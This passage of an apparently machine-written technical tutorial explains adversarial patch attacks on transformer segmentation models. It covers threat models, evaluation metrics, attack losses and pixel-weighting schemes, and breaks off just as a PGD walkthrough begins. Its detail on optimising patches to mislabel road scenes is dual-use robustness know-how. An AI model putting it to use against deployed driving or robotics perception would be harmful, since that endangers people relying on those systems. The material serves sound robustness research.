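# Adversarial patch attacks on transformer segmentation models

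## Transformer segmentation models and the bounded patch

Semantic segmentation assigns one class label, such as road, sky or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Driving systems, robots, photo editors and medical imaging software use it. In 2021, transformers overtook the older convolutional networks on standard benchmarks for this task. A transformer is a neural network that computes a description of each place in an image by mixing in information from other places. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixel values an attacker has optimised to make a model err. The attacker changes only that region, but the model may mislabel pixels well outside it.

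### From image to label map

*Segmenter* (Strudel, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) is a good first example because it is about the plainest transformer for segmentation. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ squares, each $P$ pixels on a side. (The literature also calls these squares patches, but here "patch" always means the attacker's.) A 512 × 512 image with 16-pixel squares has 1,024 of them, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model multiplies these values by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that encodes the square's position. The result is a token, the vector that represents that square from then on.

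A stack of layers then revises the tokens, 12 layers in most versions of Segmenter and 24 in the largest. In every layer three learned linear maps turn each token into a query, a key and a value, and self-attention combines them:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query. Written out for token $i$, the new value is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, with weights

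$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the new value is a weighted average of values from all over the image. Because of the exponential, one token can dominate this average as its score rises. If all 1,024 keys have the same score, each gets about 0.1% of the weight. Raising a single score by 7 gives that token 52% and shrinks the share of every other token. This is why attention is the first place to look for the cause when a local change has distant effects.

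Several such operations, called heads, run in parallel in each layer. The layer adds their output to each token, then passes each token separately through a small two-layer network. Attention is therefore the only step in Segmenter's encoder that carries information between tokens.

After the last layer a decoder turns tokens into scores. The simpler of Segmenter's two decoders is a linear map that gives every token one logit per class, a logit being a raw score before conversion to a probability. With 150 classes that makes a 32 × 32 grid with 150 logits at each point, which the model stretches to 512 × 512 by bilinear interpolation. If $z_{ijk}$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$, the label of that pixel is the class with the highest one:

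$$\hat{y}_{ij}=\arg\max_k z_{ijk}$$

The other decoder learns one vector per class, processes these vectors and the tokens together in further transformer layers, and then scores each token by its scalar product with each class vector. The class vectors therefore depend on the image, so a change in one corner can in principle alter the vectors used to score every pixel.

A pixel's label depends only on which class has the highest logit. If "road" leads "sidewalk" by 0.1, a small change in the logits can flip the label, while a lead of 7 requires a much larger change. Some losses, including the multi-margin loss, turn this lead into an objective that an attacker can optimise. Labels also tend to flip in blocks. Each token in the example covers about 256 pixels, so several thousand changed pixels may correspond to a few dozen tokens.

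### How far one attention step reaches

Segmenter's attention is global. In every layer, each token averages over all the tokens, so the computation grows with the square of their number. With 1,024 tokens, each head computes about a million weights per layer. Smaller squares give more accurate outlines, but with 4-pixel squares the same image would have 16,384 tokens, and each head would need 268 million weights per layer. When Strudel and colleagues went from 16-pixel to 8-pixel squares in one of their models, its score on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes, rose from 48.1 to 49.5 (in mIoU, explained below), and its speed fell from 92 images a second to 7.

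Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SegFormer*, started from 4-pixel squares and thinned out the keys instead. Their encoder works in four stages, at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. Every token keeps its own query, but before attention the model merges keys and values, 64 into one in the first stage, then 16, then 4, and in the last stage none. *StaticSegFormer* (2026) has the whole operation in one line, with $z$ for the tokens, $W$ for the learned maps, $F$ for the length of the vectors and $R$ for the merging step:

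$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{zW_Q\,(R(z)W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{F}}\right)R(z)W_V$$

Apart from $R$ this is ordinary attention. (The letter is a trap for anyone comparing papers. In *Segformer++* (2024) it stands for the stride of the merge, which leaves $N/R^2$ keys, so a stride of 8 there is a ratio of 64 in Xie and colleagues' notation.)

For a 512 × 512 image, SegFormer's four stages have 16,384, 4,096, 1,024 and 256 tokens, and after merging each stage has 256 keys, roughly one for every 32 × 32 pixels. A token at any stage can therefore still draw on the whole image, but in less detail. Xie and colleagues found that attention stays mostly local in the early stages and becomes strongly non-local in the last. SegFormer also contains small convolutions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. Its decoder combines all four stages into logits at a quarter of the image's resolution,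 so its labels can flip in finer blocks than Segmenter's. *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility* (2026) still describes SegFormer as a widely used architecture, and *StaticSegFormer* is a pruned version of it.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) restricts attention to windows of 7 × 7 tokens, so a token outside the window gets no weight. For $h \times w$ tokens of length $C$, Liu and colleagues give the computational complexity of global attention as $4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C$ and that of attention in windows of $M \times M$ tokens as $4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$. The second terms differ by a factor of $hw/M^2$, which is about 334 for 16,384 tokens and 7 × 7 windows.

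Swin connects its windows, which would otherwise be isolated from one another, in two ways. Every second block shifts the grid of windows by three tokens in each direction, so neighbouring tokens that were separated by a border now share a window. Between stages, the model also merges each group of 2 × 2 tokens into one. A window therefore grows from 28 pixels across in the first stage to 224 in the fourth, where each token represents 32 × 32 pixels. One corner of an image can influence the opposite corner, but only indirectly, over several steps. Swin is only an encoder, so people who use it for segmentation add a decoder of their choice.

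Most experiments on these models use one of two datasets. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, 2016) presented ADE20K, which contains some 25,000 everyday scenes with every pixel labelled. Its usual benchmark has 150 classes. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presented Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities with 5,000 finely labelled images. According to *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020), these images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels and are labelled with 19 classes.

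Because Cityscapes images are large, Xie and colleagues slide a window of 1024 × 1024 pixels across each image and segment each window separately. Strudel and colleagues do the same with windows of 768 × 768. Even global attention cannot cross the edge of a window, so in Xie and colleagues' set-up, a patch at the left end of the street cannot change a label more than 1,024 pixels away.

### What the attacker may change

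Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $p$ a small array of pixel values, and $l$ a location. The operator $A(x,p,l)$ pastes $p$ into $x$ at $l$ and leaves every other pixel as it was. With a mask $M_l$ that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and with $p$ padded out to the size of the image,

$$A(x,p,l)=(1-M_l)\odot x+M_l\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, use this form in slightly different letters.

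The threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change. The attacker may set each value in $p$ to anything from 0 to 1, but the patch may cover no more than a set area; Chattopadhyay and colleagues give 5% of the image as an example. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. In *Certified Defences against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), the source of this notation, the attacker may also choose $l$.

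In the older kind of adversarial example, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so the altered image $\hat{x}$ satisfies $\|x-\hat{x}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference. On a 512 × 512 RGB image, this attacker can adjust 786,432 values, each by at most $\varepsilon$, while an attacker with a patch covering 1% of the image can adjust fewer than 8,000, each over its full range.

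The second attacker is worth worrying about for practical reasons. Kontár and Horváth (2022) point out in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* that changing every pixel slightly requires access to the system that processes the images, and that ordinary changes of light and perspective tend to swamp such faint noise. A patch only requires access to the scene. Although a patch is visible, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) argue in *Adversarial Patch* that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that someone who did notice a patch might take it for art. They also combined the two constraints by requiring patches to stay within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen starting picture, and found that a disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness.

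Comparing two attacks requires both the patch's size in pixels and the percentage of the image it covers. One per cent of a 512 × 512 image is 2,621 pixels, a square of about 51 × 51, with 51 × 51 × 3 = 7,803 colour values for the attacker to choose. On Segmenter's grid, that square touches between 16 and 25 of the 1,024 tokens, depending on its alignment. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a patch of 150 × 150 pixels by default. On a 512 × 512 image, it would cover 22,500 of 262,144 pixels, or 8.6%, well over the 5% in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' example. A 200 × 200 patch has more pixels but covers only 1.9% of a 2048 × 1024 street scene.

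Attacks within these bounds vary considerably in difficulty. An image-specific patch only has to work on the picture the attacker optimises it for, while a universal patch has to work on many pictures, including ones the attacker has never seen. The patch's location may be fixed beforehand, or the attacker may search for a good one. A digital patch is inserted with exact pixel values, whereas a printed patch is altered by the printer, the scene's lighting and the camera.

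Yatsura and colleagues demonstrated their attack on a Swin model under conditions that were easy for the attacker, with one ADE20K image, one fixed spot on the rear window of a car, and exact digital values. In their street scenes, Kontár and Horváth put the patch in the middle of the object they wanted to relabel. We can infer little from either result about a universal printed patch. For a defender, a model's ability to withstand a patch in one fixed corner is only weak evidence of robustness, because the threat model also permits every other position.

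### From a toaster sticker to label maps

*PatchCleanser* (2021) credits Brown and colleagues with the first adversarial patch attack and mentions a concurrent, digital-only attack called LaVAN. Brown and colleagues attacked image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. They optimised a single patch for its average effect over random images, locations, scalings and rotations, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and then printed it. In their best-known demonstration, a classifier labels a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence, then as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch is on the table.

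They thought the patch worked because a classifier has to report one label for an image with several things in it, so it learns in training to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expected that an object detector or a segmentation model would label the toaster patch "toaster" and that the patch would not affect the rest of the image.

Later work went against this sensible guess. *DPatch* (2018) extended patch attacks to object detectors. For segmentation, Yuan and colleagues list an attack by Nakka and colleagues that changed only a region away from the area it targeted; IPatch, which altered labels far from the patch; and work by Nesti and colleagues, who extended EOT to segmentation and tested both digital and real-world patches. In the most extreme example, from Kontár and Horváth, a 2 × 2 pixel patch on the lamp of a parked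 car changed the labels of 7,461 pixels in one Cityscapes image.

That model was DeepLab V3, a convolutional network, so transformers are not the only models in which a tiny patch can cause wide damage. The example is also a single image chosen for display, so it doesn't show how often such a patch would work. Neither does their printed patch, which caused a cylinder to be segmented as a cube in one photograph of simple solids. They call for a more thorough study of real scenes.

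What the 2017 prediction left out, I think one can say with hindsight, is context.

Strudel and colleagues chose global attention because the right label for a small square of the image often depends on the rest of the scene. With global attention, however, content elsewhere in the image can also make the model mislabel that square.

### Counting the damage

The simplest measure is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the correct label. It favours big classes: a model that gets road, sky and buildings right scores well even if it misses every traffic sign. Most papers therefore report mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class $c$,

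$$\mathrm{IoU}_c=\frac{|\text{predicted}_c\cap\text{true}_c|}{|\text{predicted}_c\cup\text{true}_c|}$$

where the sets contain the pixels that the model assigns to $c$ and the pixels that really belong to it. The mean over all classes gives mIoU, in which a class with few pixels weighs as much as a class with many.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong labels, so the model's output is compared with the ground truth, and a lower mIoU means more damage. A targeted attack seeks a particular label map chosen by the attacker, such as the same street without its pedestrian, which is one of the cases Kontár and Horváth show. The output can then be compared with the attacker's target, and a *higher* mIoU means more damage. Yuan and colleagues use both comparisons. An "mIoU under attack" of 70 can therefore mean that the model was hardly affected, if the reference map is the ground truth, or that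 the attacker almost controls its output, if the reference map is the target.

The score against the target can also mislead, because it can be high before any attack. Suppose the pedestrian fills 5,000 pixels of a 512 × 512 image and the attacker wants to change only those. A model that labels the clean image perfectly already agrees with the target on 98.1% of the pixels. The score is therefore informative only when compared with its value on the clean image, or when computed on the 5,000 pixels alone. Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem by building their targets entirely from classes that do not occur in the true label map, so an accurate model's score starts near zero.

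Then there are the pixels under the patch itself. Take a model that labels a 512 × 512 image perfectly, paste a 150 × 150 patch onto the road, and suppose the model calls the patch "signboard" and changes no other label. Counted over the whole image, accuracy drops from 100% to 91.4%, although the attack has had no effect beyond its own edges. It isn't even clear that the model has made a mistake, since the annotation says "road" and what the camera now sees there is a sticker. Yuan and colleagues leave these pixels out of their pixel accuracy. For a square patch of side $m$, with true labels $y$,

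$$\mathrm{pAcc}=\frac{\text{number of pixels outside the patch with }\hat{y}_{ij}=y_{ij}}{HW-m^2}$$

In the example this stays at 100%, as it should.

Small objects distort mIoU in a similar way, and more severely. Suppose an image contains sky, road, a building of 100,000 pixels and a traffic sign of 40 × 40 pixels in front of it. A 51 × 51 patch hides the sign completely, and the model labels the patch "building" but changes no label outside it. The sign's IoU falls to 0 and the building's to 98.4%, while sky and road stay at 100%, so mIoU over the four classes drops from 100% to about 75%. Pixel accuracy over the whole image falls by only 0.6 points. Pooling many images, as benchmarks do, reduces the effect on mIoU but does not remove it.

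A patch that covers a sign occludes it, just as a piece of cardboard would. Yatsura and colleagues point out that small objects are fundamentally hard to protect under this threat model, because a patch can cover them so that even a person could not segment them. If the sign were in full view 200 pixels from the patch and its label changed to "building", that would be a flipped label, and the explanation would have to involve the model.

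Any opaque square hides some context and may change a few labels around it, so leaving out the covered pixels does not fully isolate the effect of the optimisation. In their classifier experiments, Brown and colleagues used a plain picture of a toaster as a control, and it was much less effective than the optimised patch. The equivalent control for segmentation is a grey or random square of the same size in the same spot. Labels that change under the optimised patch but not under the plain one can be attributed to the optimisation.

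## Losses over per-pixel class scores

An attacker who wants wrong labels would ideally maximise their number:

$$F(p)=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_{ij}\neq y_{ij}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods can do nothing with this count. Suppose "road" leads "sidewalk" by 0.5 at some pixel, and a slight change to the patch cuts the lead to 0.49. That is progress, but the label is still "road" and $F$ has the same value as before. $F$ stays constant until two logits tie, then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

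The attacker therefore picks a loss $\ell$ that varies continuously with the logits of one pixel, and sums it over the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient of the sum $L$ with respect to the patch is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p}=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial z_{ijk}}\,\frac{\partial z_{ijk}}{\partial p}$$

The factor on the right depends on the model and measures how far a change in the patch moves the logit of class $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$. The loss determines only the other factor, which sets the direction and strength of the push on each pixel's logits. A single patch has limited influence and is used to attack all the pixels of an image, so the choice of loss determines how that influence is divided among them. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about how to divide it.

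### Hinge and cross-entropy, turned around

For their attack on a Swin model, Yatsura and colleagues applied the multi-margin loss to the logits of every pixel, with the true label as reference. They name the loss without printing a formula. In its standard form, for a pixel with true class $y$, $C$ classes and a margin $m$, it is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MM}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c\neq y}\max(0,\;m-z_y+z_c)$$

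A wrong class adds nothing as long as it trails the true class by at least $m$. Once it comes closer, its term grows in a straight line, without limit. (Functions with such a kink go by the name of hinge.) The gradient follows directly:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{MM}}}{\partial z_c}=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathbb{1}[z_c>z_y-m]\quad(c\neq y),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\mathrm{MM}}}{\partial z_y}=-\frac{n}{C}$$

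Here $n$ is the number of wrong classes above $z_y-m$. At the kink itself the derivative does not exist, and software normally uses zero.

The usual alternative is cross-entropy, the loss used to train most segmentation models. It turns the logits into probabilities $p_k=\exp(z_k)/\sum_j\exp(z_j)$ and takes $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y$. Its derivative is $p_y-1$ with respect to $z_y$ and $p_k$ with respect to the logit $z_k$ of a wrong class $k$.

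The example uses three pixels and three classes, with the true class listed first and $m=1$. The table also has a row for the plain margin between the highest wrong-class score and the true-class score.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2.5, 1 | 4, 3.5, 1 | 2, 5, 1 |
| Label | correct | correct, narrowly | wrong |
| Multi-margin loss | 0 | 0.167 | 1.333 |
| Its derivative for the true class | 0 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
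| Cross-entropy | 0.24 | 0.50 | 3.07 |
| Its derivative for the true class | −0.21 | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| Strongest rival minus true class | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Its derivative for the true class | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The multi-margin loss is well suited to training, where the aim is to minimise it. Pixel 1 is correct by more than the margin and needs no further change, while pixel 3 needs correcting. The loss is poorly suited to an attacker, who maximises it. Pixel 1 still has to be flipped but contributes no gradient, while pixel 3 keeps contributing even though its label is already wrong.

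The loss can grow more when no labels change than when two do. If the patch raises the rival class's score at pixels 1 and 2 to 4.1, just above the true class's score, both labels change and the total loss grows by 0.567. If it instead raises the rival's score at pixel 3 from 5 to 7, no label changes and the total loss grows by 0.667.

The imbalance gets worse with more classes. With ADE20K's 150 classes, the derivative with respect to $z_y$ is −1/150 at a correct pixel with one wrong class inside the margin, and −149/150 at a pixel where all 149 wrong classes score above $z_y-m$. Cross-entropy's derivative is never exactly zero at a correct pixel, but it is also much larger in magnitude at flipped pixels. It is about −0.002 where the true class leads two others by 7, and approaches −1 at a thoroughly flipped pixel.

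This problem exists even before the attack flips its first pixel. Yuan and colleagues found that an undefended SegFormer labels 82.1% of ADE20K pixels correctly when there is no attack. At that rate, a 512 × 512 image starts with roughly 47,000 mislabeled pixels, which contribute heavily under either loss from the first step.

The multi-margin loss probably worked for Yatsura and colleagues, despite spending gradient on pixels that were already misclassified, because neighbouring pixels share tokens and context. A change to the patch that pushes misclassified road pixels further from "road" will often also reduce the correct class's lead at adjacent pixels that are still classified correctly. How much this helps the attack depends on the image and the model.

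An attacker can avoid the dead zone by dropping the clamp and keeping only the strongest rival:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rival}}=\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y$$

The loss $\ell_{\mathrm{rival}}$ is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class (the rival) minus the score of the true class, so it is positive exactly when the pixel is misclassified. Its derivative is −1 with respect to the true-class score and +1 with respect to the rival score, whatever the size of the gap. Confidently correct pixels therefore count as much as any others, and so do pixels that the attack has already flipped. Capping the loss at $\kappa$, as in $\min(\kappa,\ell_{\mathrm{rival}})$, gives the attacker a hinge loss in which a pixel's gradient becomes zero once the rival leads by $\kappa$.

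The cap has its own drawback, which matters more for a patch than for a perturbation of the whole image. The patch may be unable to flip some correctly classified pixels, for example those outside the window that the model processes. These pixels add nothing to the gradient if their derivative with respect to the patch is exactly zero. If the derivative is small but nonzero, they add to the gradient at every step, and the capped and uncapped losses both give them full weight.

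In a targeted attack, the attacker raises $\log p_t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants at that pixel, and the derivative with respect to $z_t$ is $1-p_t$. If the second class is the target at all three pixels in the table, the derivatives are 0.82, 0.63 and 0.06, which reverses the order of the untargeted case. The pixel furthest from the target label now contributes most to the gradient, while the one that already has that label contributes very little. The common criticism of cross-entropy, that pixels the attack has already flipped dominate the gradient, therefore applies to *untargeted* attacks. In targeted attacks, the logarithm alone removes much of this problem.

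### Rules for weighting pixels

The remedies that researchers have proposed mostly keep a standard loss and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a weight. The simplest rule comes from Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack published in 2017. As Yuan and colleagues state it, the attacker raises $p_t-p_y$, the target's probability minus the true class's, summed over only those pixels that still have their true label. A pixel has weight 1 until its label flips and weight 0 afterwards. (The printed signs of the losses in their appendix do not all agree with their update rule, but the purpose of each attack makes its direction clear.)

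In a targeted attack, DAG can drop a pixel before it reaches the target class. For example, if the true label is "road" and the target is "bed", DAG drops the pixel once the patch changes the prediction to "sidewalk". When DAG uses differences of probabilities, it also gets little gradient from the most confident pixels. At a pixel where the true class's logit is 7 higher than those of two other classes, the derivatives of $p_t-p_y$ with respect to the logits are below 0.003 in size, whereas the derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to the target logit is close to 1.

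Nesti and colleagues weight finished and unfinished pixels by the size of each group. In Yuan and colleagues' version, $\eta$ is the fraction of pixels that do not yet have the target label. The attacker raises

$$\eta\sum_{\text{not at target}}\log p_t\;+\;(1-\eta)\sum_{\text{at target}}\log p_t$$

At the start, $\eta$ is near 1 and almost all the weight is on unfinished pixels. The weights are equal when half of the pixels have reached the target, and after that each finished pixel has more weight than each unfinished one. With 80% finished, a pixel that has just reached the target, at $p_t=0.5$, contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the derivative, while a pixel still far from the target contributes at most 0.2. The attacker therefore secures the finished pixels at the expense of the remaining ones.

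Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, addressed the untargeted problem. They tracked the cross-entropy during attacks on PSPNet, a convolutional segmentation network, and found that the pixels with wrong labels accounted for most of it. Their attack gives correct pixels the weight $1-\lambda$ and wrong ones the weight $\lambda$, where at step $t$ of $T$

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In a run of 100 steps, misclassified pixels have no weight at first, a third of the weight of correctly classified pixels at step 51, and nearly equal weight at the end. Gu and colleagues report that leaving $\lambda$ at zero throughout, which is DAG's rule applied to cross-entropy, does not work well because pixels that the attacker ignores can revert to the correct label after a few more steps. A fixed value between 0 and 0.5 caused similar problems late in the attack. They found logarithmic and exponential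 schedules for $\lambda$ about as effective as the linear one.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to the hard split into correct and wrong. When a pixel crosses the boundary its weight jumps, and so the direction of the summed gradient can fluctuate from step to step. They replace the split with the cosine similarity between the vector of class probabilities and a vector that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Written out, this weight is

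$$w=\frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_k p_k^2}}$$

The weights for the three pixels in the table are 0.97, 0.85 and 0.05. Pixel 3 provides 80% of their total plain cross-entropy, but only 19% of the weighted sum. In a targeted attack, the weight is one minus the similarity to the target, so it shrinks as a pixel's prediction approaches the label the attacker wants.

The published update takes the gradient of the whole product of weight and loss. As $p_y$ goes to zero, this product behaves like $-p_y\log p_y$, which also goes to zero, so ascending it at a thoroughly misclassified pixel would push $p_y$ back up. The method works as described only if the code treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. The results suggest that the code used to produce them does something like this. With changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, 100 steps of ordinary PGD reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU on PASCAL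 VOC, a benchmark of everyday objects, to 6.79%. SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost 0%.

In that paper, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3 after three steps of SegPGD but less robust after five or more. CosPGD showed DeepLabV3 as more robust from the start. A loss that wastes gradient can therefore distort the ranking of models as well as their measured robustness.

Two more recent attacks divide the pixels more finely. Both serve mainly to produce examples for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *RP-PGD*, published in 2025, distinguish pixels that were wrong on the clean image from pixels that the attack has flipped. In their test on PSPNet, fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels returned to the correct label during 100 steps of PGD, so they see little reason to spend gradient on them. At step $i$ of $N$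 the weights are

$$\lambda_{\text{still correct}}=\frac{2N-i}{2N},\qquad \lambda_{\text{flipped}}=\frac{i-1}{2N},\qquad \lambda_{\text{wrong from the start}}=\frac{1}{2N}$$

Halfway through a run of 100 steps, these weights are 0.75, 0.245 and 0.005. SegPGD would give the initially wrong pixels 0.245 as well. The difference should matter most where a model makes many mistakes on clean images, as on ADE20K. A pixel counts as flipped from its first wrong label onwards, even if it later reverts. A pixel that flips at step 5 and reverts at step 10 therefore has a weight of 0.045, whereas SegPGD would have restored it to 0.955.

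RP-PGD also has a loss term on the model's internal features. For each class, Zhang and colleagues average the features of the pixels that are still classified correctly. The attacker tries to make these averages similar so that the last layer can no longer separate the classes. This term has a quarter of the total weight.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, start from the opposite end to most of their predecessors. Their attack, EroSeg, first selects correct pixels whose highest class probability is below 0.8, on the view that these flip most easily, and then admits more confident ones. The threshold at step $t$ is

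$$\tau_t=1-0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

The first weight rises quickly, to 0.91 after one step and 0.996 after five. The aim is for flipped labels to lower the confidence of neighbouring pixels, making them easier to flip. A second weight is 0.7 for the foreground and 0.3 for the background, which assumes a background class. PASCAL VOC has one, but the 150-class ADE20K benchmark does not. On PASCAL VOC the attack pushed mIoU below 3% within ten steps, and it outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every number of steps that Song and colleagues tested.

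Their motivating experiment is weaker than the final result. They attacked only the pixels with a confidence of 1, saw little effect, and concluded that such pixels are hard to perturb. But the derivative of cross-entropy is $p_y-1$, which is zero up to rounding for these pixels. The attack had almost no gradient to follow, so the experiment cannot distinguish pixels that are hard to perturb from a loss with a vanishing gradient. Repeating it with the unclamped rival margin as the loss would distinguish the two.

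SegPGD, CosPGD, RP-PGD and EroSeg all assume an attacker who may change every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Agnihotri and colleagues state that CosPGD belongs to that line of work and not to patch attacks, and Song and colleagues test only an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, on two convolutional networks. The formulas could also be used on a patch, because the weights depend only on the model's output. The attacker would compute the same weighted gradient and apply it to the patch alone.

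These attacks might rank differently when the attacker is limited to a patch. An attacker who can change every pixel can bring mIoU close to zero, so nearly every correctly classified pixel is worth targeting. With a patch, some of those pixels may be impossible to flip, and rules that favour correctly classified pixels would then concentrate on them as the attack proceeds. EroSeg's emphasis on uncertain pixels might suit a patch better, at least in the first few steps, but it might also direct the attack towards object outlines all over the image, including those the patch cannot influence.

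### The same patch under different losses

Yuan and colleagues tested ten attacks on ADE20K with a patch of 150 × 150 pixels. The ten included DAG and the Nesti-style weighting, but not SegPGD or CosPGD. They placed the patch in the lower right corner and optimised it separately for each image over 400 steps. They summed each loss over the whole image, including the pixels under the patch.

Yuan and colleagues gave the attacker two kinds of target. *Permute* replaces every class in the true label map with a randomly chosen class that does not occur in the image, so the target might label all road pixels "bed" and all sky pixels "sink". Object outlines stay the same. They chose this target partly because someone glancing at the output would find the attack harder to notice than a scrambled map. *Strip* divides the target into horizontal bands that cut across objects, and assigns each band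 a random class that is absent from the image.

The table gives the mIoU between each undefended model's output and the attacker's target, as Permute / Strip. Higher numbers mean a more successful attack. UPerNet/DeiT combines the UPerNet decoder with a plain transformer encoder with global attention, like Segmenter's. SeMask is a segmentation model built on Swin.

| Attack | SegFormer | UPerNet/DeiT | SeMask/Swin |
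|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 54.73 / 47.80 | 81.64 / 88.26 | 30.58 / 30.47 |
| IPatch | 53.21 / 46.55 | 79.45 / 87.47 | 29.25 / 28.97 |
| DAG | 49.32 / 40.01 | 79.16 / 85.11 | 30.60 / 26.11 |
| Nesti-style weighting | 39.96 / 28.45 | 44.15 / 37.80 | 22.74 / 20.53 |
| EOT | 49.08 / 45.19 | 72.09 / 75.01 | 26.13 / 23.78 |
| AutoAttack adaptation | 58.43 / 52.69 | 84.48 / 91.31 | 33.94 / 32.91 |
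| Patch-Fool | 57.21 / 46.55 | 82.41 / 87.29 | 31.73 / 30.48 |
| Attention-Fool | 55.19 / 45.91 | 80.93 / 88.65 | 29.62 / 28.08 |
| MaxVarDAG | 45.26 / 40.92 | 67.81 / 71.64 | 27.18 / 24.56 |
| MaxAttnDAG | 47.33 / 37.89 | 69.16 / 73.84 | 29.41 / 27.23 |

The last four attacks add a term that acts on the model's attention weights. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks. Yuan and colleagues do not write out the loss they used to adapt it to segmentation. AutoAttack has the highest score in every column, 2 to 5 points above PGD.

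Plain cross-entropy (PGD) beats the Nesti-style weighting in all six columns and DAG in five, and ties with DAG in the sixth. The comparison is a flawed test of pixel weighting because the attacks also used different step sizes. Yuan and colleagues scaled the gradient so that one step changes a colour value by at most 0.005 under PGD, and by up to 1, the full range from black to white, under all the other attacks. A patch that can change that much at every step may have difficulty converging. The gap between PGD and DAG could therefore come from the loss, the step size or both.

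IPatch and PGD serve as a control in the table because they use the same loss with different step sizes. The version of IPatch in the table minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a one-hot target (probability 1 for the target class, 0 for the rest) and the model's prediction. The terms for the other classes vanish, leaving PGD's loss, $-\log p_t$, plus a constant. The two attacks' scores differ by only 0.8 to 2.2 points, always in favour of the smaller step.

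With IPatch as the baseline, both sides of the comparison use the large step. DAG then trails cross-entropy by 3.9 points on SegFormer under Permute and by 6.5 under Strip. The Nesti-style weighting trails by 13 and 18 points on SegFormer, and by 35 and 50 on UPerNet/DeiT. The step alone is unlikely to explain differences of that size, although a weighted loss could be more sensitive to large steps than an unweighted one. A proper test would tune the step for each loss separately.

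DAG's shortfall on SegFormer is consistent with its stopping rule, which drops a pixel once it leaves the true class. Under Permute, DAG reduced the share of correct pixels outside the patch from 82.1% to 7.6%. That would be close to perfect if the measure were the number of wrong labels, but the overlap with the target was only 49.32%. Many pixels evidently moved to a wrong class other than the target, and DAG then dropped them.

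The Nesti-style weighting plausibly does worse because it shifts weight towards finished pixels. That would explain why its shortfall is largest on UPerNet/DeiT, where the other attacks bring most of the image to the target and $\eta$ would become small. No one has tested this explanation, for example by holding $\eta$ at 0.5, which would turn the loss back into ordinary cross-entropy. The result is also weak evidence about the original attack, because Nesti and colleagues wanted patches that survive in physical scenes, while Yuan and colleagues measured exact digital patches, each on a single image.

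For UPerNet/DeiT under Permute, the Nesti-style loss gives a target mIoU of 44%, while the AutoAttack adaptation gives 84%. A low score from one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust. However, the three models rank in the same order under all ten attacks and both targets, with UPerNet/DeiT the easiest to control, then SegFormer, then SeMask.

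## Projected gradient descent on a patch, worked through on a Swin model

Once the attacker has chosen a loss, projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the patch slightly in a direction that raises the loss, returns any forbidden pixel values to the permitted range, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. It is called "descent" even though the attacker is increasing the loss. PGD comes from attacks on image classifiers in which every pixel may change slightly. Yuan and colleagues applied it to patches on segmentation models, as did Yatsura and colleagues in their attack on Swin.

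### One iteration, line by line

The attacker fixes an image $x$ with true labels $y$, a location $l$, a number of steps $T$ and a momentum rate $\mu$. The procedure is then:

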